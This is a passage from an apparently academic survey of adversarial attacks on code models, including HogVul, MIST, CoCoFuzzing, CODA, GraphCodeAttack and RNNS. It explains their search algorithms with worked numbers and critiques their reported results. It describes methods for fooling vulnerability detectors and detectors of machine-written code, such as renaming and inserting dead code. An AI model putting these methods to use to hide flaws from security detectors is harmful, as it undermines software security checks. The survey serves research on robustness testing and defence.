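CloneGen treats renaming as one of 15 operators. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), an attack on vulnerability detectors, searches over names and structure separately and lets each search build on the other's results. For the names, it uses particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995 that moves a group of candidate solutions, called particles, through the search space. Each particle tends to continue in its previous direction, but is also drawn towards the best solution it has found and the best that the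 whole swarm has found.

In HogVul, a particle is a list of replacement names, one for each identifier in the program. Some particles start with names whose vectors are close to those of the originals, and the rest start with random names from the candidate pool. For each identifier, HogVul then computes a velocity:

V_{t+1} = ω(t) V_t + C₁(t)(P − X_t) + C₂(t)(G − X_t).

Here X_t is the current name, P is the name in the particle's own best solution, and G is the name in the best solution overall. "Best" means the largest drop in the victim model's confidence in the correct label. The probability of updating the name is

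1 / (1 + e^{−V}).

During the search, the inertia weight ω falls steadily from 1.5 to 0.6. The weight C₁ falls from 1.3 to 0.6 while C₂ rises from 0.6 to 1.3, so each particle relies mostly on its own best result at first and increasingly on the swarm's.

The formula leaves open how to subtract one name from another. One workable reading is to count the difference as 1 if the names differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a particle renames `i` to `k`, which is also the name in its own best solution, but the swarm's best solution uses `pos`. If the previous velocity was 0.2, the new velocity at the start of the search is

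1.5 × 0.2 + 1.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.9,

which gives a 71% probability of an update. At the end of the search the same situation gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 1.3 × 1 = 1.42, or 81%. HogVul also makes random mutations with probability 0.1, which help the swarm to find names that are in neither of the best solutions.

The swarm has 20 particles and runs for at most 20 iterations. If each particle needs one query per iteration, the renaming search would use up to 400 queries.

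### HogVul's structural edits

The structural search counts the loops, branches and other constructs in the program, then picks a type at random with probability proportional to its count. It multiplies the counts of control-flow constructs by 1.8, so in a function with two loops and six constructs that aren't control flow, the probability of choosing a loop rises from 25% to 37.5%. The control-flow edits are the same six that CloneGen uses for loops, `if` statements and `switch` statements.

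HogVul then looks for the part of the program that most affects the victim model's output. Yang, He and colleagues call this step a gradient analysis, which would require more than score-based access, but the algorithm in their paper only masks parts of the code and runs the model on the result.

The two searches share the best program found so far. When one makes no progress for two iterations, HogVul switches to the other, which continues from that program and keeps its renamings and structural edits. In one example from the paper, HogVul renames `copied` to `total_read` in a file-reading function and changes `while (1)` to `for (;;)`.

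Passing on the whole program could help the attack find edits that work only in combination with others, such as loop unrolling in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments.

### HogVul's reported gain of 26.05%

Yang, He and colleagues used HogVul to attack CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. Besides Devign, they used DiverseVul and BigVul, which contain C and C++ functions from hundreds of open-source projects. They also tested HogVul without further tuning on OpenSSL and NGINX code from a fourth dataset, D2A. They compared it with ALERT, which only renames variables, and DIP, which only inserts dead code. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

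| Dataset | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 79.6% | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| DiverseVul | 50.3% | 67.3% | 86.3% |
| BigVul | 53.4% | 65.3% | 83.4% |
| D2A (OpenSSL and NGINX) | 58.7% | 63.6% | 92.3% |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 26.05%, is in percentage points. It is the mean of the reported gains over ALERT (26.37 points) and DIP (25.72 points) on Devign, DiverseVul and BigVul, although the abstract mentions four datasets. The individual results give a gain over DIP of 25.27 points rather than 25.72, which would lower the average to 25.8. In relative terms, the gains would be over 40%.

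Most of that advantage could come from having more kinds of edit. HogVul can both rename variables and change control flow, while each of its two competitors can make only one kind of edit. In the paper's ablation study, removing either the renaming or the structural edits lowered success rates, which supports this explanation.

The evidence that a particle swarm is the right way to search is much weaker. Yang, He and colleagues compared it with MHM's sampling, greedy search and a genetic algorithm by plotting the programs each one visited. The swarm's programs ended up in the most compact clusters and its final population was the least diverse, which they take as a sign of good convergence. But a search stuck in a local optimum would look the same. A more direct test would compare success rates with the same edits and number of queries for every algorithm.

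HogVul's lead almost disappears against stronger attacks. On Devign, it beat the best alternative by 2.49 percentage points on GraphCodeBERT and by 1.03 on CodeT5. On CodeBERT, it scored 87.79%, below the 91.52% of SLODA, a 2025 attack that edits whole statements. HogVul's overall average is higher, at 92.22% against 90.31%, but only because it includes CodeT5, on which SLODA has no result. On the two models where both were tested, SLODA averaged 90.3% and HogVul 89.7%. Some of the other results in this comparison come from the original papers rather than new experiments, so differences of a point or two mean little.

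HogVul appears to use queries efficiently. With 30,000 queries on Devign, it attacked 436 programs and succeeded on 88.18% of them. With the same number of queries, DIP attacked 135 programs and succeeded on 70.74%, while ALERT attacked 76 and succeeded on 66.05%. These samples are small, and ALERT's rate is well below the 78% to 82% it achieved on the same dataset in the main experiment.

The overall success rates also include safe functions that the attack made the victim model label vulnerable, which is of little use to someone trying to hide a flaw. Yang, He and colleagues therefore tested vulnerable functions separately and found that HogVul increased the share of these functions that the detectors missed, for every dataset and model they tried.

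### Planning several edits ahead

HogVul samples one structural edit at a time. AdVulCode, a 2023 attack on vulnerability detectors by Yu, Li and colleagues, chooses control-flow edits by Monte Carlo tree search, according to Yang, He and colleagues' review of earlier attacks. This method suits problems in which the value of a choice depends on the choices that follow.

For program edits, the root of the tree is the original program and each branch applies one more edit. The search follows a promising path, adds a new edit at the end, tries out a continuation, and credits the result to every edit along the path. To decide which branch to follow, the standard version of the method picks the one with the highest value of

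average result + c √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the search has tried this branch, N is the number of times it has visited the point where the branch starts, and c controls how much it explores.

Suppose the search has tried a loop rewrite ten times, with an average drop in confidence of 0.12, and a `switch` rewrite twice, with an average of 0.08. With c = 0.1, the loop rewrite scores 0.17 and the `switch` rewrite 0.19. The search tries the `switch` rewrite next because two attempts give little evidence of what it can lead to.

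Tree search can keep an edit that achieves nothing by itself if later edits make it useful. This requires additional queries, because the search must run the victim model at least once for each continuation it evaluates.

### Smaller edits as a second goal: MOAA and MIST

These searches all maximize a single score. Some evolutionary attacks instead pursue several objectives, because a program that fools the victim model after two small changes may be more useful than one that needs a complete rewrite. MOAA (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm to balance success against the number of identifiers changed, but it only renames them. MIST, the attack in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, also makes structural edits.

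MIST starts with 30 edited versions of a program. In each generation, it combines the renamings of pairs of parents to produce children, then mutates every child with either a renaming or a structural edit, chosen with equal probability. It takes new names from CodeT5's 40 most likely predictions for the context. The structural edits change loops, branches, increments, compound assignments and constants. MIST does not insert dead code because it looks unnatural.

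In this study, MIST attacks detectors that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of code. To choose its structural edits, it first counts how often each construct occurs in human-written and machine-written training code. For example, if 20% of the loops in human-written Java were `while` loops, it would convert each `for` loop in a machine-written Java program to a `while` loop with a probability of 20%. These edits move the program's structure towards the statistics of the other class. The method requires labelled examples of both classes, which an attacker may not have.

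MIST tries to minimise three quantities: the victim's confidence in the correct label, the difference in meaning between old and new names, and the number of characters changed. It looks for programs that no other program dominates, rather than adding the three quantities together. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. The following values are invented.

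| Program | Confidence | Difference in meaning | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.6 | 90 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.3 | 40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.5 | 60 |

B dominates C because it is better on every measure. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A fools the model more effectively and B changes the code less. MIST would rank both ahead of C when it chooses the next generation.

The study compared MIST with MOAA and ALERT on two detectors, CodeGPTSensor and GPTSniffer. The machine-written code came from an April 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence about detectors of code from current models. Each cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of queries to the first success.

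| Language and victim | ALERT | MOAA | MIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, GPTSniffer | 18.03% (241) | 59.94% (243) | 48.41% (97) |
| Java, CodeGPTSensor | 20.62% (184) | 49.62% (195) | 53.80% (59) |
| Python, GPTSniffer | 6.57% (244) | 51.95% (15) | 74.06% (62) |
| Python, CodeGPTSensor | 6.22% (167) | 53.55% (42) | 60.15% (49) |

MIST has the highest success rate in three of the four comparisons, and MOAA has the highest in the other, by more than 11 percentage points. On average, MIST succeeded on 59.1% of programs, MOAA on 53.8% and ALERT on 12.9%. MOAA and ALERT both change only names, so most of MIST's improvement over ALERT doesn't depend on structural edits.

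Each of MOAA's renamings seems to have changed much more text than each of ALERT's. MOAA's successful Python programs differed from the originals by about 280 characters, compared with 31 to 45 for ALERT and about 140 for MIST, even though MOAA renamed fewer than 10% of the identifiers in those programs and ALERT renamed more than half.

Some of these victim models were also very easy to fool. MOAA needed an average of 14.53 queries to succeed against GPTSniffer on Python, fewer than the 30 programs in its starting population. More than half of its successes must therefore have come before it had tested a full population, so the evolutionary search contributed little to these results.

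The study retrained CodeGPTSensor on MIST's programs. On edited Java code, the original detector recognised only 6.5% of the machine-written programs, down from 97.6% on unedited code. The retrained detector recognised 97.4%. Retraining also helped against another attack, MOAA. On Python, the retrained detector correctly classified 96.1% of the MOAA programs that had fooled the original. As in ALERT's retraining experiment, however, those programs were aimed at the original detector, not the retrained one.

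## Fuzzing guided by neuron coverage

CoCoFuzzing, a tool from 2021, guides its search by the activity inside the network, whereas most of the searches described so far use the victim's confidence. The idea comes from fuzzing, a standard way to find bugs in ordinary software. A fuzzer randomly changes a few valid inputs, called seeds, and runs the program on the results, looking for crashes that reveal bugs. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which lines and branches of the program each input executes, and it keeps a changed input as a new seed if that input reaches code no earlier one reached. If the program reads image files, for example, most randomly changed files fail its first format check, but the fuzzer keeps one that passes and changes it further to get deeper into the code.

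### What replaces crashes and branches

A neural network doesn't crash when it gives a wrong answer, and it executes mostly the same lines of code for every input. Fuzzing a network therefore needs a different sign of failure and a different measure of coverage.

The new sign of failure is an output that breaks a rule about how it should respond to a known change in the input. If an edit preserves the program's behaviour, the network's answer must stay the same. Xie, Chen and colleagues state this rule for images in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, using their 2019 tool DeepHunter. As in the attacks above, an error occurs when the network gets the seed right but a changed version wrong, so only the seed needs a label.

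The new measure of coverage is neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced. For a set of inputs T and a threshold t, it is

NC(T, t) = (units whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) ÷ (all units),

with outputs usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If one input activates units 1 and 2 of a five-unit network and another activates units 2 and 4, their joint coverage is 60%. The result depends heavily on t. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured eight image and driving networks on unaltered images. Average coverage was 85.61% with a threshold of 0 and 1.20% with a threshold of 0.75.

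*TensorFuzz* (2018) describes itself as the first work to apply coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. Some of the most favourable evidence for the approach comes from DeepHunter, which found 2,096 errors in 2,000 iterations on a small digit classifier when guided by neuron coverage, and 390 without coverage guidance. However, much of that difference depended on how DeepHunter chose the next seed. When it used the same coverage measure with the seed-selection rules of two earlier tools, which favour recent seeds, it found only 680 and 677 errors.

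### CoCoFuzzing's loop

Wei, Huang and colleagues applied the method to code models in *CoCoFuzzing*, which they describe as the first fuzzing framework for such models. The tool has ten operators for editing Java methods.

| Operator | Example |
|---|---|
| Insert an unused variable | `int qwhzkfpa = 3;` |
| Add and subtract the same number | `x = 1.0` becomes `x = 1.0 + 0.1 - 0.1` |
| Add zero | `x = 1.0` becomes `x = 1.0 + 0 - 0` |
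| Duplicate an assignment | `x = y;` becomes `x = y; x = y;` |
| Insert an unreachable `if` | `if (false) { ... }` |
| Insert an unreachable `if`-`else` | the same idea with two branches |
| Insert an unreachable `switch` | no case ever matches |
| Insert an unreachable `for` loop | the loop condition is always false |
| Insert an unreachable `while` loop | `while (false) { ... }` |
| Rename a local variable | `total` becomes random letters |

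Adding and subtracting the same number can change a floating-point result, so not every operator strictly preserves the program's behaviour. When an operator could apply in several places, CoCoFuzzing picks one of those places at random.

For each seed program, the tool runs the victim once and records the active units, meaning those with a scaled output above 0.4. It then repeats the following round up to three times:

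1. Apply each of the ten operators once to the current program, which gives up to ten mutants.
2. Run the victim on every mutant and count the active units that are not yet on the seed's record.
3. Keep the mutant with the most new units, save it as a test, and add its units to the record.
4. Start the next round from that mutant.

Suppose `sum_positive` activates units 1 to 5. A renamed version also activates unit 6, while a version with an unreachable `while` loop also activates units 7, 8 and 9. The fuzzer selects the version with the loop because it activates more new units. The next round starts from that version, and only units outside 1–5 and 7–9 count as new. Unit 6 still counts because the renamed version was not selected. If no mutant activates a new unit, the round produces no test.

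Stopping after three rounds limits how much junk code the edits add to a program. In a trial with randomly chosen edits, junk code made up 9.25% of a program after one edit and 59.60% after ten. Wei and colleagues chose three rounds because that keeps the share below about 30%, close to the 28% that an earlier study found in real projects.

Like an ordinary fuzzer, DeepHunter keeps one record of coverage for the whole run, so an input is valuable if it activates something that no earlier input did. CoCoFuzzing starts a new record for each seed, so its count measures how differently the network responds to a mutant and to the program it came from, whether or not other programs have already activated the same units.

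The loop also saves every winning mutant without checking whether the victim's answer has changed, so the paper reports average scores rather than an attack success rate. The method uses no gradients, but it needs the outputs of the network's internal units, which score-based access does not provide.

### Results against random edits

Wei and colleagues tested three models on 1,000 methods each. NeuralCodeSum is a Transformer that writes an English summary of a method and is scored by BLEU. Code2seq and code2vec (DAMP's main target) predict method names from paths through the syntax tree and are scored by F1. The baseline, Random@3, applies three randomly chosen operators in a row and saves the program after each one. The table's last column shows the most damaging operator when applied once to every method. Lower scores mean more damage.

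| Victim | Unedited | Random@3 | CoCoFuzzing | Best single edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum (BLEU) | 40.82 | 8.59 | 6.20 | 6.02 (unreachable `if`) |
| code2seq (F1) | 71.16 | 63.36 | 55.46 | 58.65 (unreachable `if`-`else`) |
| code2vec (F1) | 47.68 | 42.93 | 34.53 | 41.04 (unreachable `while`) |

CoCoFuzzing degraded all three models more than Random@3 did, and Wei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage gives meaningful guidance. But the comparison heavily favors CoCoFuzzing, because CoCoFuzzing runs the victim model on up to 30 mutants per seed and keeps the best three, while Random@3 generates only three. CoCoFuzzing is also slow, taking about ten hours to process 1,000 seeds, or 36 seconds per seed, mostly because of the coverage calculation.

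### What coverage contributes

On NeuralCodeSum, a fixed rule did at least as much damage as coverage-guided fuzzing. Inserting one unreachable `if` into every method, without any search, lowered BLEU to 6.02, compared with 6.20 for CoCoFuzzing. On all three models, the most effective single edit reduced performance more than Random@3 did, even though two-thirds of the Random@3 programs contain two or three edits.

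Random@3 is a weak baseline because it picks from all ten operators regardless of their strength, so many of its edits have little effect. Renaming a variable to random letters lowered code2seq's F1 by only 0.10 and code2vec's by 0.19. Adding zero and duplicating an assignment lowered F1 only slightly more. Inserting any of the five unreachable blocks lowered it much more on code2seq and, except for `switch`, on code2vec. In CoCoFuzzing's tests, these five blocks make up 71% of the chosen edits on NeuralCodeSum, 78% on code2seq and 79% on code2vec, while renaming makes up between 1% and 5%.

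This explains part of CoCoFuzzing's lead on code2seq and code2vec, but probably not all of it. If damage grows in proportion to the average strength of the operators used, replacing Random@3's mix of operators with CoCoFuzzing's would lower code2seq's F1 from 63.36 to roughly 60 and code2vec's from 42.93 to roughly 41. The actual scores under CoCoFuzzing were 55.46 and 34.53. The remaining difference may come from choosing the right edit for each method, which a fixed mix cannot do, or from strong edits reinforcing each other.

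The number of newly active units gives some indication of how damaging an edit is. On every model, the five unreachable blocks activated more new units on average than any other operator. Neuron coverage in the usual sense is a less reliable indicator. The unreachable `if` was one of the most damaging edits for code2seq, yet it lowered the model's average coverage from 90.79% to 88.61%. Wei and colleagues cite such results as a reason to count newly active units instead.

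A fairer test would generate the same 30 mutants for each seed and compare ways of choosing among them, such as the most newly covered units, the most inserted code, or the lowest confidence in the correct answer. Anyone who can read a network's internal units can normally read its output too, so coverage would have to work better than lowest confidence to be worth using.

Two of the baselines also look odd. Adding zero to a number, which inserts only a few tokens, cut NeuralCodeSum's BLEU from 40.82 to 8.84, while renaming a variable left it at 37.08. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's use of token order, which insertions disturb, but the same pattern could appear if the edited code was formatted differently from the model's training data. For code2vec, a separate experiment on where to insert the edits gives average F1 scores of 54.62 to 60.51 after single insertions,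 all higher than the 47.68 reported for unedited code. The same operators give scores 13 to 15 points lower in the main experiment, a gap larger than CoCoFuzzing's 8.4-point lead over Random@3 on this model.

Retraining experiments provide only modest evidence for the value of neuron coverage. Wei and colleagues trained each model from scratch on 10,000 methods, with and without edited copies, then tested it on unedited code.

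| Model | Original data | With Random@3 | With CoCoFuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum (BLEU) | 16.50 | 20.32 | 22.30 |
| code2seq (F1) | 22.98 | 23.16 | 25.01 |
| code2vec (F1) | 11.54 | 15.13 | 15.48 |

Random edits accounted for over 90% of code2vec's improvement and about two-thirds of NeuralCodeSum's. Only code2seq needed the guided edits to improve noticeably. All of these models were much weaker than the fully trained originals, and the test measured accuracy on ordinary code rather than resistance to further edits.

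### Does neuron coverage track faults?

The original argument for neuron coverage was an analogy with code coverage, since a test can't reveal a fault in a part of the system it never exercises. DeepXplore supported this argument by showing that neuron coverage distinguishes between sets of inputs far better than coverage of the network's Python code. Even the full set of 10,000 MNIST test digits covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the units in three networks. These results don't establish that raising neuron coverage finds more faults.

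*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier tools found errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that their high coverage was incidental. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also criticized coverage, concluding that it has only a limited correlation with robustness.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether test suites with higher neuron coverage fool a network more often. They took two standard gradient attacks on images and added a term to the objective that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer's units, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the term's weight, they produced 2,095 test suites with different levels of coverage. They compared the suites across eight networks, both attacks and four thresholds.

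Only two of the 64 comparisons showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Average attack success fell from 65% to 35% as the weight of the coverage term rose from zero to its maximum.

This is good evidence against maximizing coverage for its own sake. It is weaker evidence that coverage can't indicate faults at all, because the experiment traded coverage off against the attack within the same small changes to an image. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider neuron coverage useless, but warn against using it as the objective for generating tests.

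Later results are mixed. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with gradient methods. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found that coverage-driven testing uncovers fewer defects than gradient-based testing. *NPC* (2022) found that neuron coverage rose when a test suite contained more naturally occurring errors, but not always when it contained more adversarial examples.

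Another response was to design a better measure. Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold and measures how widely the units' outputs vary, individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026) that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything that the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring any input that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%.

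Kim and colleagues also reject an assumption that both sides of the debate share, that a good coverage measure must score adversarial inputs highly. A test suite of only unusual cases can expose many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. But they accept that NLC could help guide automatic test generation, and they call Yuan and colleagues' experiment on that use properly designed.

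Criticism of coverage as a measure of test quality doesn't establish whether it helps CoCoFuzzing, which uses coverage only as guidance. The experiments behind the debate also used images and driving scenes, not source code. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that coverage can approach 100% after only 25 inputs, but reply that this hardly affects a tool that compares at most three successive edits. Their reply is reasonable, since CoCoFuzzing starts a new coverage record for each seed. But starting over each time also loses the main purpose of coverage, which is to steer testing towards behaviour that no earlier test has exercised.

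### Fuzzing with feedback from the answer

A fuzzer could avoid the dispute by using the victim's answers as feedback. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) does this for systems in which several language-model agents plan and write a program together. GPT-4o rewords the programming question, rather than the code, in one of four ways that should preserve its meaning. The system under test then answers the new question several times, because a language model may fail once by chance. The fuzzer scores the question by how many of the resulting programs pass all the tests and how far the code and plans differ from those for the original question. It uses this score to decide whether to add the reworded question to the pool of seeds for further changes. In a manual check of 500 reworded questions, 99.2% kept their meaning.

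*XOXO* (2025) describes a similar feedback loop for editing code but calls it a search. The attack targets AI coding assistants. Its algorithm, Greedy Cayley Graph Search, uses simple edits, such as a renaming or a swap of two independent statements. The possible sequences of edits form a graph in which each edge adds or undoes one edit. The algorithm looks for edits that lower the model's confidence and combines them, assuming that together they will lower it further.

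For example, if one renaming alone lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.84 and a swap alone lowers it to 0.86, the search would try both together. This needs far fewer queries than testing every combination. But the search would miss edits such as loop unrolling, which helped only in combination with other edits in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues' ITGen also learns from the victim's responses, but it can use results from whole combinations of names.

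*Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as fuzzing and tests language models that translate scientific programs from CUDA, a system for Nvidia graphics processors, to the more portable OpenMP. It has 15 operators for editing programs, including adding dead code, renaming, reordering and adding comments that may contradict the code. Kaizen applies them at random places, keeps each variant that compiles and passes the developers' tests, and makes further edits to the variants it keeps until time runs out. It chooses edits without using the translator's answer or confidence.

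Kaizen uses coverage only after the model has translated the program. It runs the original and translated programs on many generated inputs, compares their results, and favours inputs that reach new code in the translation. This is ordinary code coverage, which works here because the model's output is a program.

In one example, Kaizen inserted two unused variables into a simulation of neurons, just before a line that counts down the time until a neuron can fire again. The model removed the unused variables from its translation, but also dropped the countdown line. The translation still gave correct results on three of the developers' inputs, and the error appeared only when Kaizen tried others. To show that the inserted variables caused the mistake, one would also need a correct translation of the unedited program.

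## Attacks guided by contrasting examples, and contrastive learning

The searches described so far find out which edits work by testing them on the victim model. An attacker can also compare the target program with similar programs that the victim has already labelled differently, and use some of the differences as edits.

Papers on code models also use "contrastive" for a training method that teaches a network to give equivalent programs similar vectors and other programs dissimilar ones. Researchers use this method mainly to make models harder to fool, whereas contrasting examples guide attacks on them.

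### CODA: borrowing edits from the second most likely class

CODA, the attack introduced in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023), compares the target program with a similar program that has a different label. The victim model's prediction for the similar program is different, but so is the program's behaviour, so it isn't an adversarial example. Some differences between the two programs, such as the type of loop or the variable names, don't affect behaviour, and CODA copies only those into the target.

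In the paper's example, CodeBERT correctly labels a bubble sort as sorting code, with 96.52% confidence. Changing the sort's loops to `while` loops and renaming `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, to match a program that checks for palindromes, makes CodeBERT label it a palindrome check with 90.88% confidence. ALERT failed on this program, and so did CARROT, a 2022 attack that renames identifiers and inserts dead code by hill climbing.

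CODA works in four steps:

1. Run the victim on the target program and note the label with the second-highest confidence.
2. Sample 256 training programs that have this label and that the victim classifies correctly. Replace every name in them with a placeholder, encode them with CodeBERT, and keep the 64 most similar to the target as reference programs.
3. Edit the target's structure so that it resembles the references. CODA has 20 rules for loops, branches, arithmetic and constants. It makes 64 edited versions and keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the references.
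4. Pair the target's names with names from the references and rank the pairs by similarity in meaning. Apply the renamings in that order, querying the victim after each, until its answer changes or no pairs remain.

The rules in step 3 choose between equivalent constructs according to how often each appears in the references. If the references contain 90 `while` loops and 30 `for` loops, CODA turns each `for` loop in the target into a `while` loop with 75% probability. MIST later chose its structural edits in much the same way.

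After the first step, CODA needs only the victim model's predicted label, not its confidence. But it takes its reference examples from the victim model's training data, which an outside attacker may not have.

### CODA's results

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on five classification tasks each, producing 15 victim models. They report that CODA revealed 88.05% more faults than CARROT and 72.51% more than ALERT. Each program on which an attack succeeds counts as one fault, so the rate of revealed faults is the same as the ASR.

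| Victims (five tasks each) | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 42.94% | 38.48% | 73.04% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.88% | 46.69% | 73.62% |
| CodeT5 | 33.91% | 40.99% | 70.96% |
| All 15 | 38.6% | 42.1% | 72.5% |

The margins are relative; in absolute terms, CODA leads CARROT by about 34 percentage points and ALERT by about 30. CODA had the highest rate on all 15 victims, from 27.37% for GraphCodeBERT on clone detection to 98.87% for CodeT5 on vulnerability prediction. It also used 70% to 79% fewer queries than ALERT, depending on the model.

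The paper prints identical figures for CodeT5 on two different tasks, and they don't fit the printed averages. If the averages are right, CODA's rate on one of those tasks should be about 38.6% rather than 78.07%. Six of the ALERT rates also match those in the original ALERT paper to two decimal places, although Tian and colleagues say they averaged ten runs of every experiment. If they took these rates from the earlier paper, CODA and ALERT may not have been tested on exactly the same models and programs.

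Part of CODA's lead comes from structural edits, which ALERT can't make. With renaming alone, CODA's average falls to 58.6%, still 39% higher than ALERT's in relative terms. Structural edits helped mainly when the references guided them. Choosing the rules at random gave 61.0%, hardly better than making no structural edits.

The choice of references matters even more. With 64 references drawn at random from the training data, CODA succeeded on only 29.0% of programs, fewer than ALERT. When Tian and colleagues sampled 64 references from the second most likely class and used them all, regardless of similarity, the success rate was 57.8%. Sampling 256 from that class and keeping the 64 most similar raised it to 72.5%. About two-thirds of the improvement over random references therefore came from using the right class and the rest from similarity.

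Tian and colleagues also argue that CODA does well because it searches a much smaller space of names. Their own tests give this only limited support, because the success rate rose with the number of reference programs, from 29.0% with one to 72.5% with 64 and 74.9% with 128. This result agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that the candidate pool matters more than the search algorithm. Duan and colleagues make the opposite choice from CODA and take candidate names from the code snippets least similar to the target.

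Four raters scored the naturalness of CODA's and ALERT's programs at around 4.5 out of 5, and CARROT's at 2.94. After retraining on CODA's programs, the victim models correctly classified 73.95% of a separate set of CODA's adversarial programs, 65.67% of ALERT's and 62.19% of CARROT's.

### Mining code patterns that separate the classes

Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, compare whole classes of programs rather than individual programs. Their attack, GraphCodeAttack, finds syntax-tree fragments that are common in programs with one label and rare in programs with other labels, then inserts them into the target program as dead code.

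The attack first runs the victim on its training programs and sorts them by predicted label. It then looks for the set of patterns with the lowest total penalty. For two classes, the penalty for a pattern P is

(A without P × B without P) + (A with P × B with P),

where each term is the number of programs in class A or B. The result is the number of pairs, one program from each class, that the pattern fails to tell apart. With 100 programs in each class, a pattern that occurs in 80 programs of class A and 10 of class B has a penalty of 20 × 90 + 80 × 10 = 2,600. A pattern that occurs in half of each class has a penalty of 5,000, and one that separates the classes perfectly has a penalty of 0.

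GraphCodeAttack inserts a mined code pattern, such as an `if` statement with an unknown condition and body, next to the statement whose removal would most lower the victim's confidence in its prediction. A decision tree, trained to predict the victim's label from the patterns in a program, helps choose which pattern to insert. A separate CodeBERT model fills in the unknown parts, and the attack puts `false &&` in front of the condition so that the code never runs. The attack repeats these steps until the victim's prediction changes or it runs out of queries or time.

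GraphCodeAttack had the highest success rate on five of six victims. Its best result was 84.1% for GraphCodeBERT on authorship attribution, compared with 61.5% for ALERT and 59.8% for CARROT. It did worse than both on GraphCodeBERT for clone detection, with 5.3% against ALERT's 8.0% and CARROT's 10.2%. Nguyen and colleagues report average improvements of 30% over CARROT and 33% over ALERT, which are relative figures equal to about 14 percentage points each.

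The experiment doesn't show that the mined patterns are better than ordinary dead code. Both competing attacks only renamed identifiers, as Nguyen and colleagues used the version of CARROT that does so at random. A fairer baseline would insert generic dead code in the same places, especially since generic unreachable blocks degraded model performance so much in the CoCoFuzzing experiments. The insertions were also large. In vulnerability prediction against CodeBERT, they averaged 57% of the original function's length, while ALERT changed 13% of the tokens.

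### RNNS: predicting the next name from earlier successes

RNNS, the attack in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, also borrows names from real code, but it guides its search with the results of earlier substitutions rather than with programs that have other labels. It collects every variable name in a dataset and converts each to a vector with an encoder. When a new name lowers the victim model's confidence, RNNS looks for more names in roughly the same direction in the vector space.

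To decide which variable to rename first, RNNS tries 16 short names for each and measures how much the victim's output varies. It then updates a direction d and computes a search point:

d ← 0.8 d + 0.2 (E(new) − E(old)),

search point = E(new) + d,

where "new" is the best name so far and "old" is the one it replaced. Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates, `total` were at (0.5, 0.5), and `flag`, at (0.7, 0.4), lowered the victim's confidence. If d starts at zero, it becomes (0.04, −0.02) and the search point is (0.74, 0.38).

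RNNS looks up the 60 real names closest to this point and tests them on the victim. It considers only names whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.85 to the original name's vector and whose lengths differ from the original's by fewer than four characters. It runs up to six rounds per variable. Looking up names doesn't query the victim, so the pool can be much larger than ALERT's.

RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 victims, which came from six tasks and three pre-trained models. It averaged 68.2%, compared with 52.7% for MHM and 49.8% for ALERT. It also averaged the fewest queries per program, with 734 against 790 for MHM and 1,021 for ALERT, but it needed the fewest on only eight of the 18 victims.

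Removing the limits on similarity and length, which keep the new names close to the old ones, raised success rates by a further 2 to 18 percentage points. These results are for non-targeted attacks. When RNNS had to make CodeBERT name one particular wrong author out of 66, it succeeded only 6.4% of the time.

RNNS also attacked the retrained models with new programs, which ALERT's retraining experiment did not do. After retraining, its success rate against CodeBERT fell from 46.50% to 12.90% on clone detection and from 73.39% to 51.88% on authorship, but rose from 69.18% to 95.37% on vulnerability prediction. Retraining apparently made the vulnerability detector easier to fool, even if it could recognise the adversarial programs it was retrained on.

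### How contrastive learning works

RNNS depends on an encoder trained to predict hidden tokens, as CodeBERT was. Contrastive learning instead trains an encoder by comparing programs. It needs no task labels, only pairs of programs known to be equivalent, which behaviour-preserving edits can produce automatically.

For each program, the encoder should give its equivalent partner a more similar vector than it gives the other programs in the batch. The loss is

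−log [ e^(s⁺/t) / (e^(s⁺/t) + Σ e^(s_k/t)) ],

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity to the partner, s_k is the similarity to the k-th other program, and the temperature t controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

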